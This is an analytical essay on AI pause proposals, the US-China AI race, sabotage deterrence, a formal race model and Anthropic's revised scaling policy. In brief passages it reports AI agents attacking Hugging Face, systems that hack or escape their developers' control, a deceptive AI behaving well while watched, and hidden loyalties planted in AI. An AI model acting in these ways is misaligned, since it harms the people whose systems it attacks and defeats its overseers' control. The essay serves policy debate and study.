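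The team wants the switch built before countries agree to use it. People who disagree about when to stop can still agree that stopping should be possible, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely, which might take decades.

The "off switch and halt" scenario is the only one without a "high" rating, but the ratings are judgments by people who already favored a halt. The team also seems to assume that countries will keep the agreement, although it admits that the agreement would be hard to implement and is "not a complete strategy". A government with an off switch can still decide not to use it while its own companies are winning.

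### Keep AI as a tool

Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He calls AI that lacks at least one of these traits "Tool AI". For example, a system could be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to do much else, or it could answer questions on any subject but leave every action to people.

He proposes four measures. Developers would report how much computing power they use, and the law would cap it for both training and running a model. Chips could enforce the caps, much as phones enforce some security rules. Anyone who built AI with all three traits would be liable for any harm it did, even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits. Developers would also have to provide strong guarantees of safety before building the most dangerous systems.

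This plan has a clearer end state than most calls for a halt because it describes what people should build instead. Its weakness is that people can turn tools into agents. A programmer can often do this by connecting a question-answering model to other software, and customers pay for systems that can finish a job alone, so the caps matter more than whether a system is called a tool.

Aguirre does not rule out more powerful systems forever, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that choice once people have the necessary science and institutions. The main proposals differ most in what would end them:

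| Proposal | What it stops | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of larger models | A date |
| Surgical pause | The same, just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals catching up |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier models | A working regulator |
| MIRI's halt | Frontier AI everywhere | Good reason to believe that work can continue safely |
| Tool AI | AI that combines all three traits | A decision by humanity as a whole |
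| Permanent ban | Superintelligence | Nothing, unless lawmakers repeal it |

### From a statement to a bill

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. It was easy to sign partly because it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree or who would enforce the ban.

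Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a regulatory pause for other advanced AI.

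The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. The department would also work with the State Department toward international bans. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

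The sponsors' definition of superintelligence is unusually wide. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that exceeds human ability. The difference is large, because a ban on AI that matches people is a ban on AGI. Both descriptions also include AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

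Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. ABC News considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control, and in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligence.

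### The November lawsuit

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

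Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains the legal theory. The nonprofits argue that the companies are violating California's Unfair Competition Law in five ways:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
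- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The hacking claim looks easiest to connect to existing law, since breaking into computers is already illegal. Congress has passed no law against building AGI, so the plaintiffs are asking a judge to do what lawmakers have so far declined to do. The court had not ruled by the day after the filing.

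One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the Sanders bill in September because it wanted "a more measured approach", but seven weeks later it asked a court for a freeze. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Can anyone enforce a halt?

*Pause For Thought* lists three ways a total stop could fail. Countries outside the agreement could keep working, which people who want to stay ahead of China consider a decisive problem. Better training methods could make it possible to train dangerous models on smaller computers, and ordinary computers would keep improving. Eventually someone might train a dangerous model on a laptop, and governments would have to restrict all computing or abandon the stop.

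In the debate, Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She expected developers to evade a ban by renting computers abroad, and she feared that enforcement could lead to war, quoting Yudkowsky's advice that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Supporters reply that only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so governments have a practical place to start. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest international monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, to slow improvements in training methods. Manheim points out that treaties don't have to be perfect to be useful. Countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and fewer have nuclear weapons than would without arms agreements.

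The chip argument is good for the near future because large data centers are hard to hide. It gets weaker as technology improves, and a ban on publishing ideas would be much more intrusive than a limit on chips. A halt is therefore more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it permanently. When Alexander tried a forecasting tool in 2023, the most severe limits on computing power he could set delayed transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. A thirty-year delay would still be valuable if researchers used it well.

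### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies might jump ahead when it ended, skipping smaller steps they could have learned from. The size of the jump would depend on the length of the pause. Suppose the computing power a company can buy for a dollar doubles every two years. After a six-month pause, the same budget would buy about 19% more, so the jump would be small. After six years, it would buy eight times as much. Companies could make the jump larger by stockpiling chips during the pause.

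The best reply is that governments could limit computing power itself and raise the limit slowly. Aguirre's caps could work this way, and so could an agency that approved one step at a time. The objection is strong against a long pause that ends on a fixed date, but much weaker against a halt that governments lift gradually.

### What would people lose?

Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have shown that the value of longer lives could justify a considerable risk. Alexander adds the dangers of a world without AI. In 2023 he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. Matthew Barnett shared Bostrom's worry about pauses that never end, and gave the ban on aboveground nuclear tests as an example.

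Supporters of a halt reply in part that it would not stop all useful AI. Casar says his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs, and Aguirre thinks tools can provide most of what people want. That is plausible for problems such as finding new drugs, but less convincing for aging, where progress may require the kind of general research ability that a halt would forbid.

Supporters of a halt can also argue that people haven't consented to the risks of superintelligence. Sick people whom AI might save haven't consented to a halt either, but many people see a moral difference between failing to rescue someone and putting that person in new danger. Someone who cares only about the number of lives lost won't accept that difference and will have to compare the risks directly. Alexander made that comparison and remained open to short, carefully timed pauses, which he thought could make AI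 much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

### Does alignment research need better models?

Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research done before capable models existed had led people into dead ends. Amodei makes a similar point about that year's pause letter. If they are right, a halt would deprive researchers of the capable models they need to study.

The objection that a halt would leave researchers too little to study was stronger in 2023. Even Amodei now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which they could keep studying during a halt. They would not know whether their results applied to superintelligence, but supporters of a halt want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence to find out.

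They also disagree with Belrose about how to interpret good results. She took developers' success in training language models to refuse harmful requests as a sign that alignment was going well. Others in the debate replied that a deceptive AI would also behave well while people had power over it. Even better behavior from more capable models won't settle this, so researchers need ways to find out why a model behaves as it does.

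### Would a ban catch today's AI?

The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, fund, release or possess a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and getting around restrictions to hack computers. People could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

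The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason argues that, by this description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use, and the objection is sound. Read literally, the deception rule might cover a poker program that bluffs. A ban on possession would also weaken the reply about alignment research, because scientists could not keep a deceptive model to study.

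Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities. Some supporters may want the bill to cover the most advanced current models, since they think developers have already gone too far. But a law that could send people to prison should be explicit about covering those models.

A narrower definition has its own problem, which Belrose described in 2023. If a law covers only models above a certain size, companies will build smaller ones that do the same work. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by banning specific activities, such as letting a model train its successor without human review. Casar's skinny bill moves toward this approach, but the Sanders bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

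## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Many people in the US government, and some at AI companies, worry more about who builds AGI first than about what developers might build, which is the main worry of those who support a halt. People concerned with who is first want the United States or its allies to keep their lead, meaning the time by which they are ahead of their nearest rival. They almost always have China in mind as that rival.

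People with this concern have very different plans. Some officials want American companies to go as fast as they can. Dario Amodei wants democracies to build a lead together, so that they can bargain with it and have time to be careful. Others would merge the leading Western companies into one project.

### Racing

The argument for racing is short:

1. Whoever leads in AI will have a decisive economic and military advantage.
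2. China won't slow down, whatever the United States does.
3. Falling behind is therefore more dangerous than anything likely to go wrong by moving fast.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Axios reported the remark along with his claim that the Chinese won't pause. Donald Trump took the same view five days later. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he worried about giving up America's edge and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. But he was hardly weighing the dangers of AI against the danger of losing that edge, since he also said that robots "are not going to be taking over the world" (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

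David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until March, has made two separate arguments, one of which is about China. In June he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that too much regulation could make it lose that lead (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. Anthropic had recently asked for the government to have the power to block models that fail independent safety tests, and Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue that such rules would give Chinese developers an opening. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that American regulators can't control what a Chinese lab releases.

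Sacks's argument in September was mostly about the companies' motives. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objected to two things they wanted in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). One was an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel. The other was a government approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes companies pay when their products cause harm. Sacks thinks the fear of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful. He also told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

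These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the American lead is as important as Sacks suggested in June, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would use it up just as a compulsory one would. He could answer that other American companies would be free to overtake them. That might save the lead, but the slowdown would then achieve very little.

The second step of the argument for racing is also open to dispute. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and that their goal is "not to achieve AGI". In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the idea that America must race because China won't slow down "complete BS". Their statements are useful evidence about the government, but several Chinese companies say they want AGI,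 and China's leaders could change their minds if they saw the United States getting close. Bessent himself sounded less absolute in November when he said that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce the risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between two countries would also be extremely dangerous if its owner couldn't control it. Racing makes the most sense to someone who expects AI to decide the contest and to be fairly easy to control.

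### A coalition of democracies

Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese victory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and saying, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." But he also takes loss of control seriously. In Semafor's summary of his position in January 2026, he wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

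In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only temporarily, by protecting its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping the best chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily stronger, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined or supported it. As more countries did so, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

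A coalition that is well ahead can also spend some of its time on safety without being overtaken. Amodei has emphasized this use of the lead more in his writing since the summer of 2026. It most clearly separates him from Bessent and Trump, who want to keep the lead but show little interest in using it to work on safety.

Export controls on chips are central to the plan because they can widen the lead without making any frontier developer go faster. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper about two possible futures for 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI. It said their task now is largely to avoid "squandering" this advantage and making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, which is a reason to look for independent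 support for the policy.

The plan relies on the coalition's lead both for safety and for bargaining, but each month spent on safety reduces the advantage the coalition can bargain with. It would have no advantage left if it spent the whole lead on safety, so it can't slow down much and still bargain well. It would have to divide the lead between the two, and Amodei doesn't say how.

The coalition might also make the race worse. A country that expects to face a superior military alliance has a strong reason to build AI faster or steal it, and it may not believe a promise that the winners will be generous. The coalition's members might also misuse their power at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That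 is a good principle, but a government that believes it is racing for survival will find it easy to make exceptions.

### One Western project

Sam Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments could merge the leading AI efforts. The most careful analysis of a merger limited to the West is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that looks at three effects: racing, security and the concentration of power. It splits racing into two parts:

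| What merging would affect | How it could help | How it could backfire | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | They would have no Western competitor to beat | Teams inside the project might race, and nobody would compete to look safer | Less racing, though perhaps not much less |
| Racing with China | Pooling computing power could widen the US lead | China might merge its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the American one | Unclear |
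| Security against theft | There would be fewer systems to protect and more government help | A bigger prize could attract earlier and more serious attacks | Unclear |
| Concentration of power | Rules could limit what the project may do | Nobody outside would have similar AI or the expertise to expose abuses | More concentrated |

It is also uncertain how a race with China would go. A single US project might innovate less than several competing ones. China might feel threatened enough to try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the US government had created the project to beat China, the government might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

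Forethought thinks the merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. It would make the model harder for anyone to steal, which should keep out many criminals. But China has the resources for a serious attempt, and a merger would give it a stronger motive.

The main concern in the note is that a single project could concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good products to the public, so many people and organizations get access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work closely with the US government, which would remove one of the few independent centers of power. Someone could more easily give the project's AI a secret loyalty to one person or group, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

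Safeguards could reduce the danger. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But competing companies have to offer access to survive, whereas a monopoly would offer it only because of a policy that someone could change. Forethought has not seen a plan whose safeguards it considers nearly strong enough.

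It concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", but stresses that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident of the opposite. It favors improving both kinds of arrangement over pushing for either one.

Forethought may have been too optimistic about having several Western projects. In 2024 it thought that regulating the bad effects of racing between them was "pretty feasible", but two years later federal AI legislation has largely stalled. That makes the present arrangement look worse, but does little to answer the worry about power. A government that hasn't managed to pass rules for several companies may not be much better at restraining a single one that it depends on.

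### The lead as a budget

A lead works like a budget of time. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for six months before its rival catches up. It can also spread the delay over a longer period. Let L be the lead in months, and let s and r be the speeds of the leader and the rival as fractions of their normal speed, assuming that both normally progress equally fast. As long as the rival is moving faster than the leader, it catches up after:

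Months until overtaken = L ÷ (r − s)

Some results are:

| Lead | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader at half speed, rival at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If the rival doesn't slow down, the leader can give up only L months of progress, however it spreads them. Working at half speed for 18 months causes the same nine-month delay as stopping for nine months. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Eli Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. Even a nine-month lead, the high end of Sacks's estimate, wouldn't allow a one-year delay. The last column shows how much more the leader can slow down with the same lead if the rival also slows down a little.

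A company usually has less time to spare for safety than its country does. Anthropic can slow down by no more than its lead over the next company and stay ahead, and that company is more likely to be OpenAI than anyone in China. If a law made all American companies slow down together, the limit would instead be their lead over China. This is a good argument for binding rules, even for people who worry mostly about China, because competition between American companies may be using up time that the country could spend on safety.

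As Forethought notes, treating the lead as a budget also has an awkward implication: speeding up now could reduce racing later, because a bigger lead gives the developer more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. This reasoning is sound if the developer does pause. But a promise to pause later can justify almost any acceleration today, and at every stage the developer will have a reason to save the lead for a slightly more dangerous moment.

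The amount of time a developer can slow down without losing its lead matters most if being overtaken would be a disaster. Someone who thinks the rival is about equally careful, or that second place is tolerable, can recommend a longer slowdown than the lead allows.

### How big is the lead?

The best recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in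 cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months.

These figures measure the gap between open and closed models. They could be mistaken for the American lead over China, because the best closed models are American and the best open one is Chinese. But Ergo, an American model, is further behind than Kimi, a Chinese one, so the figures can't be measuring the distance between the two countries.

They also leave out unreleased models, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese developers may have private models too. A race depends on what each side has in its laboratories, but release decisions alone can change the public gap. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November, so Chinese models could seem to catch up while Anthropic's internal lead stays the same.

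Benchmark scores may also make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, and a model that matches an older American one on these may still do worse on long or unfamiliar work. The estimated lag depends heavily on what people measure, and is three months overall but six or seven in cybersecurity.

Even a perfect measurement of today's gap wouldn't show how long the leader could safely stop. Followers can copy published ideas, learn from a leader's products and avoid its mistakes. If China is only three months behind partly because it learns from the leader, it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy, and the leader could safely stop for more than three months. But if Chinese agents stole the weights of the best American model, most of the lead could disappear in a day. A company can therefore gain some time for safety work by improving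 its security, without building anything more capable.

Computing power could matter more if AI comes to do most AI research. A country with many more chips could then run many more artificial researchers, and a lead of a few months could grow quickly. This supports Amodei's emphasis on chips. It also means a small gap today is weak evidence that the gap will stay small.

### Tegmark: the winner loses control

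The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei's entente proposal in 2024. He argued that developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a suicide race because the country that finishes first would get a system it can't control and lose along with everyone else, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gets a weapon it can use.

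The formula for comparing a careful developer with its rival shows when his argument holds. Suppose "disaster" includes both loss of control and a permanent dictatorship, and that the chance of disaster is 20% if the United States wins and 60% if China does. Raising the American chance of winning from 50% to 80% then lowers the total risk from 40% to 28%. But if the chance of disaster is 90% whoever wins, raising the American chance of winning doesn't change the total risk. These numbers are invented, but they show that staying ahead helps only if the leader has a reasonable chance of keeping control.

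Some readers of Tegmark's reply thought that he underestimated the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because both can believe that a dictatorship with controllable AGI would be terrible and very hard to end, yet disagree about whether anyone will have controllable AGI. Tegmark answers that even people who fear dictatorship much more than extinction shouldn't build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He wants both countries to develop powerful AI tools that they can control, while nuclear weapons continue to deter either from conquering the other.

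His argument is hard to dismiss while Evan Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki say that alignment is unsolved. It would be much weaker if researchers found reliable alignment methods, and someone who shares Rohin Shah's doubts about misalignment need not accept it even now. It is also a stronger argument against racing than against a coalition that would actually use its lead to work on control, though a few months may not be enough time for that work.

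### Dung: racing isn't even in a country's own interest

Tegmark's objection depends mostly on loss of control. The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author make a broader case in a 2025 paper. They argue that racing wouldn't serve the interests of even a country that cared only about itself, and they give three reasons.

Critics think those who race to stay ahead underestimate the risks. Moving fast leaves less time for safety research to succeed, and it can make nuclear war more likely. A country that believes its rival is about to gain total superiority might attack while it still can.

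They also think racers overestimate the prize, because they doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else. A nuclear power that came second would still have its weapons and might build similar AI within months. This bears directly on Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter. If the advantage from winning is large but limited, it justifies a much smaller risk of catastrophe.

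Finally, they think racers neglect alternatives such as international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. These could provide most of the benefits with far less risk.

The second point seems the most useful, because people who want to race usually claim that the advantage would be decisive but don't show how. Whether it would be is uncertain. A sufficiently advanced AI might find ways to disable a rival's nuclear forces, and governments may not want to risk assuming that it can't. Even if domination is doubtful, war remains a danger, because a frightened government will act on what it believes the winner could do. The third point depends on whether the alternatives work. Both countries must be able to check that an agreement is being kept, and deterrence has its own problems.

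### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A country sees a rival getting close to superintelligence.
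2. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may dominate the world. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. Both outcomes are bad for the country that is watching, so it has a reason to sabotage the project.
4. The rival expects this and doesn't try to race ahead in the first place.

Sabotage could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a country might openly attack power plants or bomb data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to grow into a wider war. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive, including by making more chips at home.

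The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require either country to trust the other or sign anything. But it also means that a country that gets too far ahead invites an attack, so the large advantage Amodei wants for democracies could make them a target.

The main doubt is whether governments could tell when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to a launch, which is easy to recognize. Sabotage has to come earlier, while the rival is still doing research that looks much like ordinary AI development. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show whether the model inside is about to start improving itself. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, even though it had all the records, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less.

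A government that waited for certainty before sabotaging a rival's AI project might act too late, but acting on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary training run. Better spying would help it time an attack, but the target could move its work to hidden sites or copy the model to several places. Sabotage also depends on security gaps, which companies that want to protect their lead are trying to close.

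## What competition does to a developer's plan

A developer that wants to use its lead to work on safety still has to keep track of its rivals, and several companies say they take fewer precautions than they would like because of rivals. A simple mathematical model explains how competition can reduce precautions even when everyone in a race understands the danger. Developers' behavior since 2023 fits the model in some ways and contradicts it in others.

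### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The rules are:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
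4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level by choosing s − d, and win by going slightly lower. It has two options:

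- **Overtake.** The follower's AI then works safely with a probability of about s − d, so this option is worth s − d.
- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.

As long as overtaking is worth more, the follower has a reason to cut its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. The cuts end when both options are worth the same:

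s − d = s(1 − e), so s = d ÷ e

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is also the paper's result.

For example, let the lead be 0.1 and the enmity 0.5. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake with just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would overtake. At a safety level of 0.2, both options are worth 0.1 and the follower stays where it is. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise its safety to 0.4. The chance of disaster for some other values is:

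| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both teams in this race know the risk exactly and would prefer to avoid a disaster, but the leader can't be more careful without losing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The race model is a little less bleak, because a team with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still win.

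### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. Their most surprising finding is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
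|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two equally ignorant teams are competing, each expects to win half the time, so dropping a precaution would often spoil a win it would have had anyway. If five such teams are competing, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by taking that risk.

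Knowing every team's capability is safer in this table than knowing only one's own, but it is more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, if capabilities range up to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

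In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were almost totally ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks, and Jakub Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's prediction scores gives rivals even more information. Under the 2013 model, this openness seems to have a downside. But that doesn't mean developers should keep their capabilities secret, because they can't agree on shared limits without comparing models, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

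### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a single winner determines the outcome and that any developer can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Real developers release a series of AI systems, and no amount of delay guarantees that they will solve alignment. They also disagree about the risk, so an overconfident team may take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

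The model has no regulators and no agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or adopting common aims. It also has no customers. If customers prefer safer products, precautions can earn back part of what they cost. Let b be that part. A team's score is then c − (1 − b)s, and the same reasoning as before gives:

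s = d ÷ (e × (1 − b))

When the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety would double from 0.2 to 0.4 if customers repaid half the cost of precautions. If they repaid all of it, no developer would have a reason to skimp. But customers can only reward safety that they notice. A business will notice an agent that deletes its files, but it can't easily tell whether the developer took risks during training.

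The model is more useful for its general predictions. It predicts that developers will weaken their precautions when the race is close, when they dislike the idea of a rival winning, and when safety slows them down.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test because the company promised to stop and then changed its mind. The 2023 version required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. The Anthropic version history and the changelog in the policy itself record what happened next:

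| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safety measures fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise; replaces fixed tests with a broader judgment; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires its current level of security to stop sophisticated insiders |
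| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Keeps version 3.0's reasoning about rivals |

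Some of the changes strengthened the policy. Version 3.0 also introduced the regular risk reports, and version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. But the promise to stop was the part that would have set Anthropic back the most in a race.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the decision in almost the same terms as the race model. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated,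 verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected the pressure, before it had to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise as it was becoming more likely to matter.

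Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It can also argue that a promise it expected to break would have protected nobody. Still, many people understood the promise as binding, and they now have good reason to discount any promise that a developer can rewrite on its own.

What replaced it is a set of promises that depend on competitors:

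| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly speed up research, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument about its own | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
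| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if it is level with a careless rival. In the race model, the leader takes the fewest precautions in that situation. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it did with some releases in November, but outsiders can't rely on that as they could on a rule.

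### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google

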